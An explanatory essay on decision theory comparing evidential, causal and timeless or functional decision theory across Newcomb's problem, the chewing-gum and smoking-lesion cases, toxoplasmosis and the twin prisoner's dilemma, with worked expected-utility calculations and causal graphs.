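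Spohn admits that his account is weak where people first hear of the problem with the boxes already in front of them, as many would, because a decision can cause the forecast only if it comes first. He replies that a rational person was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as most people already believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the matter. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that this goes against common sense, because people reconsider their views and sometimes reverse them.

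TDT doesn't have this difficulty with timing, because the output of a computation has no date. A predictor can work out on Monday what a program will return on Tuesday, even if the program hasn't decided anything by Monday. But TDT gives up the strongest advantage of Spohn's approach, which is that it uses only ordinary causal arrows. The arrow from a computation's output to a forecast is not an ordinary causal arrow.

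### Imposing a theory on a population

Writers on both sides often say that their theory gets Newcomb's problem right, but seldom say by what standard. Sjölander (2026) proposes one in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. By this standard, the best theory is the one that would give a population the highest average utility if a policymaker could make everyone in it follow that theory, for instance through education.

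To calculate that average, Sjölander adds a node $D$ for the agent's decision theory. His graph for Newcomb's problem also has a node for the agent's model of the situation and one for background factors such as age, sex and education. The background influences the agent's theory, model and act, as well as the forecast. No arrow connects the act and the forecast. $D$ has an arrow to the forecast because a predictor might pick up traces of the theory itself in someone's body language or neural activity.

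Assume that the agents' models are correct and that the forecasts are accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. If the policymaker imposes EDT, everyone takes one box, and if she imposes CDT, everyone takes both. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. The average gain from imposing CDT is then

$$E[U \mid do(D=\text{CDT})] - E[U \mid do(D=\text{EDT})] = 1{,}000 - \Delta \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

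CDT does better only if $\Delta$ is smaller than the ratio of the small sum to the large one, here 0.001. An effect of one percentage point leaves the average one-boxer 9,000 dollars better off. Sjölander assumes that theories which prescribe the same act to everybody affect the forecast in the same way, so a theory that made everyone take one box for some other reason, as TDT might, would score the same as EDT.

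The figure of 0.001 is equivalent to the earlier threshold. If the predictor correctly detects the imposed theory with probability $p$, then $\Delta = 2p - 1$, which exceeds 0.001 when $p$ exceeds 0.5005. But a record of successful forecasts doesn't measure $\Delta$. If the predictor looks only at people's background, and that background strongly influences which theory they adopt, its record may be very accurate even though $\Delta$ is zero. Teaching everyone to take one box would then cost each of them a thousand dollars without changing any forecast.

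Sjölander's standard probably won't persuade a convinced two-boxer. The policymaker acts before the forecast, so this is the same as the unbreakable resolution, except that the policymaker makes it for a population. Someone standing in front of the boxes can agree that an education in one-boxing would have made her rich and still ask what she gains now by leaving a thousand dollars behind.

### A predictor that someone could build

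Nozick thought that people would disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes at 60% accuracy. But at that level the formulas above give an expected payoff of 600,000 for taking one box and 401,000 for taking both, and Neal thinks that many people would take one. A 60% predictor needs no superhuman powers, and Neal describes how to build one in reply to philosophers who dismiss the problem as science fiction.

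His predictor sorts people into categories by traits such as education, height and brain volume, and bases its forecasts on how often people in each category take one box. To learn those frequencies, the organisers would have to put a sample of people in front of boxes and use faked evidence to convince them that the forecasts had a certain accuracy. They would then adjust the claimed accuracy and try new samples until the forecasts were that accurate. This procedure would be possible, though expensive and dishonest.

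There is a little evidence that people are predictable enough. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had forecast their choice from their answers to earlier questions. No such program existed, and the stakes were about a dollar. 65% of the people took one box. Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly. Neal warns that 70% is probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

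One of his numerical examples has two categories:

| Category | Share of all people | Share who take one box | Chance that the predictor fills the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 5% | 13.9% |
| Second | 20% | 55% | 100% |

With these chances, the forecasts are correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. Someone who follows EDT and doesn't know her category values one box at 770,000 and both at 231,000. Within each category, though, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more on average than taking one (140,000 against 139,000 in the first category, and 1,001,000 against 1,000,000 in the second). One-boxers are richer overall because 73% of them are in the second category, where everybody's box is full.

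A person who knows her category and its chance of a full box learns nothing about the forecast from her own choice, so EDT agrees with CDT. Much of Neal's paper examines how much people can know before the two theories agree. For example, if the overall accuracy is 70% and two categories contain 80% and 20% of the population, someone who knows her category but not how its members tend to choose should expect an accuracy of about 72% in the large category and 63% in the small one. Both figures are well above the threshold.

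Neal argues that people should take both boxes from this predictor, and uses a simpler game to explain why. In his *impersonal* Newcomb problem, the predictor makes one forecast for everybody and fills all the closed boxes if most of the population would take one box. Participants learn only that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. If someone thinks the two equally likely beforehand and considers herself typical, taking one box should make her 80% confident that the boxes are full. Under EDT, taking one box is therefore worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. Yet all the closed boxes have the same contents, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer, and the objection that two-boxers end up poorer does not apply.

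In the original problem, the links between one person's choice and the forecast are more tangled. They might run through genes, religion, or books that half the town has read. Neal thinks that the person choosing should take both boxes if she knows the exact links, whatever they are, and so should also take both if she doesn't. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects this type of inference. He sees nothing inconsistent in choosing differently before and after learning the links, because her choice is evidence about what is in the box only before she learns them. Anyone who insists that this change makes no practical difference is assuming that only causes matter. That assumption is the point in dispute, and the impersonal game makes it attractive without proving it.

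### When the predictor runs the decision

Neal reaches the opposite verdict about predictors who are nearly always right. He argues that only a detailed simulation of a person's thoughts could be that accurate. Yudkowsky had described such a predictor in an example about Andy, a person whose mind runs as a computer program. Before Andy chooses, the predictor copies him and his surroundings, plays the copy the same recorded instructions that Andy will hear, and fills the closed box according to what the copy does.

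Neal's argument draws on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind is how it works and not what it is made of. On that view the simulated person is conscious, and nobody facing the boxes can tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, her choice does cause the contents of the real person's box. Suppose that she gives this an even chance and that, if she is the simulation, she cares what the real person receives. Taking one box gains a million in one case and loses a thousand in the other, for an average gain of

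$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

So CDT recommends one box, without needing a node for an abstract computation. The argument depends on the simulation having experiences. If a predictor could prove what a program will return without creating a mind that experiences the choice, a causal agent would know that it was not a simulation and take both boxes. Naive TDT would still take one box, because the proof depends on the program's output just as the simulation does.

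### One record, two predictors

The method of prediction matters more to naive TDT than to its rivals. For example, two predictors might each correctly predict 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. One uses the two categories above. The other calculates the output of the agent's own program, without simulating any experiences, on a faulty machine that reports the wrong answer 23% of the time. The agent knows which predictor it faces but not its own category.

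| Expected dollars for one box / both boxes | Forecast from categories | Forecast from the program |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 770,000 / 231,000 | 770,000 / 231,000 |
| CDT | 311,000 / 312,000 | Both better by 1,000 |
| Naive TDT | 311,000 / 312,000 | 770,000 / 231,000 |

Setting a program's output doesn't move anybody from one category to another. If the modeller draws no arrow from the agent's output to the statistics, the chance of a full box stays at about 31%, and a naive TDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. But people in the same category may reason in similar ways, in which case their past choices and the agent's present one partly share a computation. TDT has no general rule for such loose correlations, so the modeller has to judge whether to draw the arrow.

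An evidential one-boxer must assume that a correlation is a reason to act even when the act doesn't influence the thing it is correlated with. Anyone who accepts this must also accept giving up a thousand dollars in each of Neal's categories. A causal two-boxer must assume that only the effects of this physical act count, even when the prediction came from the same computation that is now producing the act. The two-boxer must also accept leaving with a thousand dollars almost every time.

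The timeless argument for one-boxing requires two premises. The first is philosophical, that to decide is to settle the output of a computation wherever it runs. The second is empirical, that this predictor's forecast depends on that output. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem describes the predictor's track record but not its method, so it doesn't establish whether the second premise is true.

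## The chewing-gum gene: a correlation without a predictor

When Nozick published Newcomb's problem, he compared it with cases in which a choice is evidence of some misfortune but doesn't cause it. He thought people should clearly ignore the evidence in those cases, and he asked one-boxers to explain why Newcomb's problem was different. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that it is no different. In their example, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. Rulers who do this are often overthrown, but only because uncharismatic rulers tend both to do it and to provoke revolts.

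The best-known version is the *smoking lesion*, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them lung cancer. *Functional Decision Theory* values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. As in Newcomb's problem, one act brings a sure $1,000, and the $1,000,000 depends on something already settled. Yudkowsky uses chewing gum instead because readers find it hard to set aside the fact that smoking does cause cancer.

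### An alarming habit that protects people

In Yudkowsky's story, a medical study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. Then other researchers discover that most chewers carry a gene called CGTA. They publish separate death rates for carriers and non-carriers:

| Share who die of abscesses | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
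|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 89% | 99% |
| Non-carriers | 8% | 11% |

Gum protects both groups. The researchers also show in a test tube that saliva from chewing gum kills the bacteria responsible. Their explanation is that the gene makes people prone to abscesses, and that natural selection has given carriers a habit that helps a little. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation in the whole population reverses within each subgroup.

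The story's headline figures don't fit the table. The death rate among all chewers must lie between 8% and 89%, so it can't be 90%, and the rate among abstainers must lie between 11% and 99%, so it can't be 10%. For consistent figures, assume that half the population carries the gene, and that 95% of carriers but only 5% of non-carriers chew gum. Then 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers are carriers, and

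$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{gum}) = 0.95 \times 0.89 + 0.05 \times 0.08 \approx 0.85$$

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{no gum}) = 0.05 \times 0.99 + 0.95 \times 0.11 \approx 0.15$$

An agent who follows EDT in its simplest form compares these two numbers and gives up gum. An agent who follows CDT cuts the arrow from the gene to its own chewing, so it gives the gene a probability of 50% on either option:

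$$P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{gum})) = 0.5 \times 0.89 + 0.5 \times 0.08 = 0.485$$

$$P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{no gum})) = 0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.11 = 0.55$$

This agent chews gum. Sjölander uses the smoking lesion as his main example because it is fairly uncontroversial, and he treats it as an ordinary case of confounding. Here, the death rate is about 70 percentage points higher among chewers than among non-chewers, even though chewing gum reduces it by 6.5 points.

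Chewing gum is better for carriers and also for non-carriers, but this makes a calculation unnecessary only if having the gene is independent of the choice. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, CDT requires causal independence and EDT requires probabilistic independence. Chewing doesn't cause anyone to have the gene, but it is evidence of having it.

### One gene, two computations

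Yudkowsky adds a node for a computation to the graph, even though nobody in this story predicts anything, because people who reason in the same way reach the same decision. If Mary and Norman each work out what is best for themselves by the same method, an observer can infer either decision from the other.

He supposes that the gene affects chewing by determining which of two decision procedures a person runs. Procedure E is simple EDT and returns "avoid gum". Procedure X is some other decision theory and returns "chew gum". The gene has no influence on what either procedure returns, just as the choice of which sum to key into a calculator has no influence on the answer to either sum. The graph has five arrows:

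- Gene → Act
- Output of X → Act
- Output of E → Act
- Gene → Abscess
- Act → Abscess

A person's act copies the output of whichever procedure that person runs. In Yudkowsky's version every carrier runs X and everyone else runs E. To match the figures above, let 95% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers run X. (He also describes chewing and abscesses as independent once the gene is known. That would remove the last arrow, but his own table requires it.)

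The abscess is downstream of the program's output $O$, but the gene is not. When naive TDT sets $O$, the gene therefore keeps the same probability $g$ for both options:

$$P(\text{death} \mid do(O = \text{chew})) = 0.89g + 0.08(1-g)$$

$$P(\text{death} \mid do(O = \text{avoid})) = 0.99g + 0.11(1-g)$$

Chewing lowers the chance of death by $0.03 + 0.07g$, which is positive for every value of $g$. The agent's knowledge of its own program changes how worried it should be, but not what it should do:

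| What the agent knows about itself | Chance of carrying the gene | Chance of death with gum | Chance of death without gum |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs X | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| It runs E | 5% | 12% | 15% |
| Nothing | 50% | 48.5% | 55% |

Simple EDT goes wrong by comparing the table's 85% for chewers who run X with its 15% for abstainers who run E, as if giving up gum could turn one kind of person into the other.

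Yudkowsky describes the same mistake as a contradiction. Someone who runs X might think, "If I avoided gum, I probably wouldn't have the gene." She is imagining that X returns "avoid" for her but "chew" for everyone else who runs it, as if one multiplication had two answers. If X returned "avoid", the whole population would avoid gum, and avoiding it would no longer be evidence about the gene.

### Why the gene is not like a forecast

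The gene and Newcomb's forecast are both settled before the agent chooses, and the physical act affects neither. In the graphs, an arrow runs from the algorithm node to the forecast, but no path of arrows runs from that node to the gene. The gene helps determine which computation a person runs but does not depend on its result.

*Functional Decision Theory* makes the same distinction without a graph. A good predictor uses a model of the agent's decision procedure to work out what the agent will do, whereas a lesion is only statistically related to smoking. An agent who takes this difference into account can take one box and smoke, though Gibbard and Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently do both.

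A sceptic may suspect that TDT's supporters draw the arrow wherever it gives the answer they want, but the supporters can reply using only causal reasoning. A causal agent would bind itself to one-boxing before the forecast but refuse to bind itself to giving up smoking, because it would lose a pleasure and be just as likely to get cancer. So the two problems differ even by a causal theorist's standards. But this doesn't prove that the difference still matters once the boxes are full, and a two-boxer will say it has disappeared by then.

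CDT and TDT agree about gum, so the case gives no reason to prefer TDT to CDT. It matters for TDT because it removes an objection to one-boxing. The objection is that one-boxing can be justified only by treating every correlation as a reason to act, in which case one-boxers would have to give up gum as well.

### Noticing the urge to chew

Some defenders of EDT argue that it recommends chewing too, once the agent knows enough about herself. The gene presumably makes people chew by giving them a craving for gum. An agent who notices this craving already has evidence that she carries the gene. The craving screens off the gene from her choice, so chewing is no further evidence of the gene, and only the protection that gum gives still matters to her decision. Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defence*, with the craving as the "tickle".

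If she noticed a craving that occurs only in people who run X, she would know that she is in the top row of the last table. She would then compare 85% with 95%, and EDT would recommend gum. If she noticed no craving, she would compare 12% with 15%, and EDT would again recommend gum.

This defence works only for people who can detect their own motives. The philosopher Ellery Eells tried to extend it to people who feel no craving. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes Eells's solution, the *metatickle*, which is a fact about the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells assumed that a hidden cause can make a rational person chew only by giving her beliefs and desires that make chewing look best. If she knows those beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about the cause from her choice.

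Jeffrey made a similar argument about the end of deliberation. At the start, a person's leaning towards gum may be news to her, but by the time she acts she has taken it into account. Eells eventually described a repeated process in which a person makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence, and reconsiders. Yudkowsky points out that this process may never end. Huttegger thinks the main weakness is that Eells and Jeffrey said too little about how beliefs should change during deliberation. Skyrms had also shown that deliberation doesn't reliably make EDT and CDT agree, even on Eells and Jeffrey's assumptions. Huttegger changes one of those assumptions and finds that the theories agree more widely, conflicting only where a person expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

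The forum post *Is EDT correct* imagines an agent that is less than fully effective because it sometimes ignores the conclusion of its reasoning and acts on impulse. If the gene affected those impulses, chewing would be evidence of the gene even for an agent that knew its own reasoning perfectly. The post recommends that EDT evaluate the conclusion of the reasoning instead of the final act, which is close to setting an algorithm node.

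The tickle defence is a problem for evidential one-boxers, because Eells's version also leads to taking both boxes. Yudkowsky wants a theory that recommends chewing gum and taking one box, and he notes that applying the defence to gum but not to boxes would be arbitrary without a reason to treat the two cases differently.

The two calculators suggest a reason. An observer who has inspected both machines completely but hasn't done the multiplication doesn't know what either will display, yet she expects the displays to match. Similarly, an agent that knows its program and motives still doesn't know what the program will return. Self-knowledge therefore removes the correlation between the agent's choice and the gene, but not the one between its choice and an accurate forecast, because only the forecast depends on what the program returns.

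### Who were the chewers?

The statistics in the story are hard to explain. Yudkowsky observes that in a population of causal theorists, or of evidential theorists who accept the tickle defence, everybody would chew gum as soon as the research on the gene came out. Chewing would then be no evidence of carrying the gene. If only some people had read the research, there would still be no correlation among those who had, and an agent that knows the statistics is one of them. His two procedures avoid this problem by making carriers and non-carriers respond differently to the same information.

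But this makes the story a doubtful objection to EDT. The forum post *preferences:decision theory :: data:code* argues that a gene that causes people to chew must do so by affecting how they decide, so they cannot also be following EDT. If a population consistently followed simple EDT, it would contain no chewers, and nobody could collect the alarming figures about them.

The figures could instead come from people who had never thought about the gene. An agent that has read both studies and is comparing theories of choice would then have to judge how closely it resembles those people. The more it knows about how it differs from them, the less it can infer about its own genes from their habits.

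*Smoking Lesion Steelman* accepts that the smoking version was ill-posed and tries to repair it with agents that cannot read their own source code and don't know their utility function. Such an agent can learn about itself from its choice, much as the robot with the doubtful brakes could learn which line had built it. EDT and CDT can recommend different choices in the repaired problem, but it is less useful for judging TDT, because Yudkowsky excluded agents that cannot observe their own utility function.

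### Cats and a parasite

Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, makes the same comparison with toxoplasmosis, an infection by a parasite that lives mainly in cats. The wiki entry *Smoking Lesion* also recommends this version, calling the one about smoking needlessly confusing. Infected rats are less afraid of cats, and some scientists have speculated that infected people are more attracted to them. Altair assumes for the sake of the example that this is true, and draws two arrows:

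- Infection → Adoring cats
- Infection → Symptoms

Let $C$ stand for adoring cats and $N$ for having symptoms. Adoring cats has a small value $s$, and symptoms have a large cost $B$. For EDT the expected utilities are

$$EU_{\text{EDT}}(C) = s - P(N \mid C)\,B$$

$$EU_{\text{EDT}}(\neg C) = -P(N \mid \neg C)\,B$$

EDT therefore recommends adoring cats only if

$$\frac{s}{B} > P(N \mid C) - P(N \mid \neg C)$$

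CDT uses $P(N)$ as the probability of symptoms for both options, so adoring cats is always better by $s$. Suppose $s$ is 1, $B$ is 100, and symptoms affect 6% of people who adore cats, 3% of those who don't, and 4% of people overall. Under EDT, adoring cats has an expected utility of −5 and not adoring them −3, so EDT rejects cats. Under CDT, the values are −3 and −4, so CDT recommends them. Altair objects less to EDT's particular condition for recommending cats than to its having one at all, since adoring cats has no effect on whether someone is infected.

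Altair saves TDT for the prisoner's dilemma, but TDT is easy to apply here. The algorithm node's only arrow goes to adoring cats, so setting that node gives the same numbers as CDT.

The example has its own weaknesses. Adoring cats is hardly a choice, and the parasite is supposed to produce this fondness, so anyone who notices it in herself can use the tickle defence immediately. A more natural question is whether someone who already knows how she feels about cats should get one. But real cats can pass on the parasite, so readers would have to ignore a causal link they know about, as they do with smoking.

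## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about their own payoff. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his magazine columns, uses these payoffs:

| Payoff to the player | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

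Defecting is better by 2 if the opponent cooperates and by 1 if the opponent defects. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each instead of the 3 they could have had by both cooperating. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, with the other player's choice in place of the forecast. The resemblance is closest when the opponent is a copy of the player, a case that *Functional Decision Theory* calls the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma.

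### One output, two possible results

Suppose the players are two computers in separate rooms, running the same program on the same inputs. The graph is the same as for Newcomb's problem, except that the copy's act replaces the forecast.

If the algorithm node's value is "cooperate", both players cooperate and get 3. If it is "defect", both defect and get 1. The payoffs of 5 and 0 have probability zero, because they require the two acts to differ. A naive TDT agent therefore cooperates. So does an EDT agent, who takes its own cooperation as proof that the copy will cooperate. A CDT agent sets only its own act, so it gives the copy the same probability $q$ of cooperating whichever act it chooses. It expects $3q$ from cooperating and $1 + 4q$ from defecting, so it defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1.

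Altair traces TDT back to Hofstadter's idea of *superrationality*. Hofstadter starts from the claim that if reasoning alone determines the right choice, all good reasoners will make the same choice, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Each player then only has to ask whether it is better for everyone to cooperate or for everyone to defect. He thinks this holds even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes. A child who first writes 49 and then corrects it to 39 will also change her mind about what the other children wrote, without thinking that her correction changed their answers.

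Superrational players must be rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on indefinitely. TDT requires only that the players run the same computation. Two copies of a mediocre program therefore meet TDT's condition, but two brilliant people may not if they reason differently.

Copies can also choose at random. If each cooperates with probability $p$, using its own source of randomness, the expected payoff is

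$$3p^2 + 5p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 3p - p^2$$

This rises until $p = 1$, so Hofstadter concludes that cooperating with certainty is best. In some other games, copies do better by randomising. The two pumping stations described earlier get nothing if both pumps stay shut. If each controller opens its pump with probability $p$, the town's expected payoff is $6p - 10p^2$, which peaks at 0.9 when $p = 0.3$. A naive TDT agent that considers only "open" and "shut" will miss this option, so the modeller should include random choices among the possible outputs.

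### An opponent who may not be a copy

Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty friends by letter. Each made one choice, which counted in a separate game against each of the other nineteen. Each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He hoped most would cooperate, but fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

One of them, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time and guessed that about a third of the others would cooperate. He worked out that defecting would then pay roughly three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. Buresh used his own mind to estimate what the others would do, but treated that estimate as if his own decision had no bearing on it.

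Altair's graph for an opponent of uncertain type has two nodes above the opponent's act. One is the agent's own algorithm node, because the opponent might also be running TDT. The other, labelled "Not TDT", represents anything else the opponent might be running. The agent cooperates if it is nearly certain that the opponent's choice will match its own. If the opponent's reasoning is unconnected to the agent's, defection is again better whatever the opponent does. A TDT agent therefore defects against someone who is known to always cooperate.

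A simple model covers the cases in between. Suppose that the opponent runs the same computation with probability $s$, and otherwise cooperates with probability $c$, independently of the agent's choice. Setting the algorithm node gives

$$EU(\text{cooperate}) = 3s + (1-s)\,3c$$

$$EU(\text{defect}) = s + (1-s)(1 + 4c)$$

Cooperating gains 2 if the opponent is a copy and loses $1 + c$ on average if it isn't. It is therefore better when $2s$ exceeds $(1-s)(1+c)$, which simplifies to

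$$s > \frac{1+c}{3+c}$$

If unrelated opponents always defect ($c = 0$), the agent should cooperate when the chance of facing a copy is above 1/3. If these opponents always cooperate ($c = 1$), the threshold is 1/2. It is higher in the second case because defecting against a cooperator gains 2, while defecting against a defector gains only 1.

The results of Hofstadter's experiment don't show whether his friends chose well, because that depends on whether their decisions were linked. If the fourteen defectors all reasoned in the same way, a different conclusion would have led all twenty friends to cooperate and receive $57 each, so defecting cost each of the fourteen $14. If they decided independently, a defector who switched alone would have received $3 for each of the six cooperators, or $18 in total, so defecting earned her $25 more.

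In this model, similarity $s$ is the probability that the opponent is an exact copy of the agent, which can differ from the rate at which their choices match. Suppose that an opponent's choice matches the agent's 80% of the time, whichever option the agent takes. EDT values cooperating at 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and defecting at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, so it recommends cooperating. TDT's recommendation also depends on why the choices match. If 60% of opponents are copies and the rest toss a coin, then $s$ is 0.6, above the threshold of about 0.43, and TDT recommends cooperating. But the players might agree only because similar upbringings led them to adopt different programs that happen to return the same answer. In that case, an agent that knows its own program defects, because its choice has no influence on the opponent's.

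### Cooperators in a changing population

Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's successor to TDT, an agent chooses the output of its decision function for every instance of that function. Against a copy, FDT recommends the same choice as naive TDT. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) has FDT agents compete directly against agents that follow other theories. Topper also finds that FDT does well on more classical problems in game theory, and argues for extending it to human problems.

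A simple hypothetical contest shows how much success in such an environment can depend on who else is in the population and how well players recognise one another. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 7 and mutual defection 4, and that a defector who meets a cooperator gets 10 and leaves the cooperator with 1. With these numbers, cooperating always costs a player 3 and gives the opponent 6. Let a fraction $f$ of a large population be FDT agents and the rest CDT agents, who always defect. Players meet at random, and a signal shows a player's type correctly with probability $r$. FDT agents cooperate whenever the signal indicates another FDT agent. The average payoffs are

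$$\text{FDT: } 4 + 6fr - 3\left[fr + (1-f)(1-r)\right]$$

$$\text{CDT: } 4 + 6f(1-r)$$

If better-paid types become more common, FDT agents increase their share when $f$ exceeds $(1-r)/(2r-1)$, provided that $r$ is above 1/2:

| Accuracy of the signal | Share of FDT agents needed for FDT to spread |
|---|---|
| 100% | Any |
| 90% | More than 12.5% |
| 75% | More than 50% |
| Two-thirds or less | Impossible |

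To spread, FDT agents must earn more than CDT agents, which is harder than merely benefiting from cooperation. At 75% accuracy, FDT agents earn more with this rule than they would if they all defected, provided they make up over a quarter of the population. At a share of 40%, they average 4.45 instead of 4. But CDT agents average 4.6, because FDT agents sometimes mistake them for their own type and cooperate. FDT agents could therefore be choosing well for themselves and still be dying out. The result of such a contest depends partly on how recognisable the players are, so the winner isn't necessarily the best theory of rational choice.

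### Changing one policy or both

Two people can agree that the twins run identical code and still disagree about what would happen if one twin chose differently. MacDermott and colleagues trace the disagreement to two meanings of "intervening on a policy", where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation. They use causal graphs with an extra node for each agent's policy. The player knows that the shared source code will compile into the same policy for both twins, but can only find out what that policy does by deciding.

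On the *physical* reading, an intervention changes the result of compiling the code on one machine. The source code is a common cause of the two policies:

- Source code → Player's policy
- Source code → Twin's policy

An intervention on the player's policy cuts the arrow into it and leaves the twin's policy as it was. Defecting is then better.

On the *logical* reading, an intervention changes how the code compiles wherever anyone compiles it. The graph has an arrow directly between the policies:

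- Player's policy → Twin's policy

Setting the player's policy now also sets the twin's, so cooperating is better. The arrow reflects the deciding player's point of view, and the twin could draw it the other way. EDT recommends cooperating in either graph, because observing one's own act gives information about the twin's act along any open path.

The twin case therefore separates choosing a whole policy from reading causation logically, two ideas that give the same answer in Newcomb's problem. An agent that chooses a whole policy but reads causation physically will take one box, since its policy influences the forecast, yet it will still defect against its twin. To reach cooperation by intervention, it must also read causation logically. Altair points out that Spohn, whose decision node was enough to recommend one-boxing, didn't reach mutual cooperation in his 2003 treatment of the one-shot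 prisoner's dilemma.

Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend the logical reading in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They argue that a player who is free to cooperate or defect controls her algorithm's output, and therefore her twin's, because both run the same algorithm. A causal theorist will say that this stretches the word "control". If someone edited the source code to make it cooperate before compiling it for both machines, the edit would cause both twins to cooperate. But once the machines are running, each twin can cause only its own move.

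MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, proposes a compromise that uses causal decision theory to evaluate characters as well as acts. Defecting can then be the right act even if it is best to be a cooperative person, for example because other people can detect a cooperative character and respond to it. This explains why a causal agent would want to become cooperative before anyone copied it. But the compromise still recommends defecting to an agent that is already facing its copy, so both twins will get 1.

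The logical reading also has a practical problem. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent could find out the effects of a logical intervention. However, Abram Demski, who defends FDT, suggests in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that learning might naturally favour the logical graph. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself will see their acts match every time, and may find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation than to discover that the two run on different computers.

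Schwarz questions whether the theory needs impossible suppositions. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who cooperates here", which is an ordinary claim that could be true or false. If its twin has the same code, the twin is presumably that kind of agent too. This avoids supposing a mathematical falsehood. But a causal theorist can object that an agent deciding what to do now isn't deciding what kind of agent it has been all along.

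### Are they running the same algorithm?

All of this assumes that there is a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. MacAskill argues that there isn't one, using a variation on the two calculators. In his example, a foreign calculator puts a minus sign in front of every answer where ours has none, and leaves it out where ours has one. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the two calculators compute different things, but if it means "positive" there, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that physics doesn't settle the question and that any answer depends on how we interpret the symbols. In that case FDT yields no definite recommendation, and TDT has the same problem.

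One commenter replied that the two calculators are plainly isomorphic, meaning that a simple translation turns one's answers into the other's. A predictor's simulation might output "deux boîtes" where the agent outputs "two boxes". The agent can allow for this as easily as for a difference in weight or speed.

The Bayes net supports this reply, because it doesn't require the displays to be identical. If $O$ is the product, one display shows $O$ and the other shows $-O$. Both still have $O$ as a parent, and anyone who reads one display can predict the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that a technician has crossed the copy's wires, so that it defects when the program returns "cooperate" and cooperates when the program returns "defect". Returning "cooperate" now gives the player 0 and returning "defect" gives 5, so a naive TDT agent defects. The agent's choice depends on how the output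 affects each machine's physical behaviour, which renaming the output doesn't change.

Altair's survey of work on programs that read each other's source code includes another way to cooperate without being identical. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only if its opponent has identical code, so even a trivial difference makes it defect. Vladimir Slepnev's program from 2010 instead cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Given enough time to search for proofs, two such programs cooperate even if their code differs. Slepnev's program isn't a full version of TDT, because it also cooperates with opponents that would have cooperated anyway.

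MacAskill has a stronger version of the objection. Most accounts of physical computation allow many ways of matching physical states to computational ones, so a single process may count as running many algorithms. Part of the American economy might match the agent's algorithm under some translation. An agent that set the algorithm's output would then have to imagine a different economy too, even though the economy is irrelevant to its choice. Demski agrees that a successful theory must not have this consequence. One possible test is whether someone could write down the translation without already knowing the output. The translation of "deux boîtes" passes, because anybody can write it down beforehand. If someone can construct a translation only by running the algorithm and then matching its steps to economic data, the translation doesn't help predict the economy, so the net needs no arrow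 to the economy.

Demski also doubts that rival views can avoid relying on facts about computation. If whether an animal is suffering depends on what its brain computes, then people who care about suffering also need such facts. He adds that Bayesians already accept that probabilities depend on the person assigning them, and that the links between computations might be subjective in the same way. He admits, though, that more indeterminacy is worse than less.

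These replies work well for two copies of a program and for a simulation written in another language. They help much less with two people who share some habits of thought, because no short translation turns one person's deliberation into the other's. For such people, $s$ in the formula above would have to summarise a vague resemblance, and two sensible modellers could give it values on opposite sides of the threshold.

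## Transparent boxes: choosing after seeing the prediction

In the cases so far, the agent chooses without knowing the forecast, the gene or the other player's move. Now suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so the agent knows before it chooses whether the predictor put a million dollars in the large box. *Functional Decision Theory* credits this version to Gary Drescher. The predictor fills the large box if and only if it expects the agent to leave the small box behind on seeing that both are full. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that the agent sees a million dollars.

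### Updating on a full box

The graph is the one for Newcomb's problem with an extra arrow from the forecast to the act, because the agent now sees the result of the forecast before acting:

- Algorithm node → Forecast
- Algorithm node → Act
- Forecast → Act
- Forecast → Money
- Act → Money

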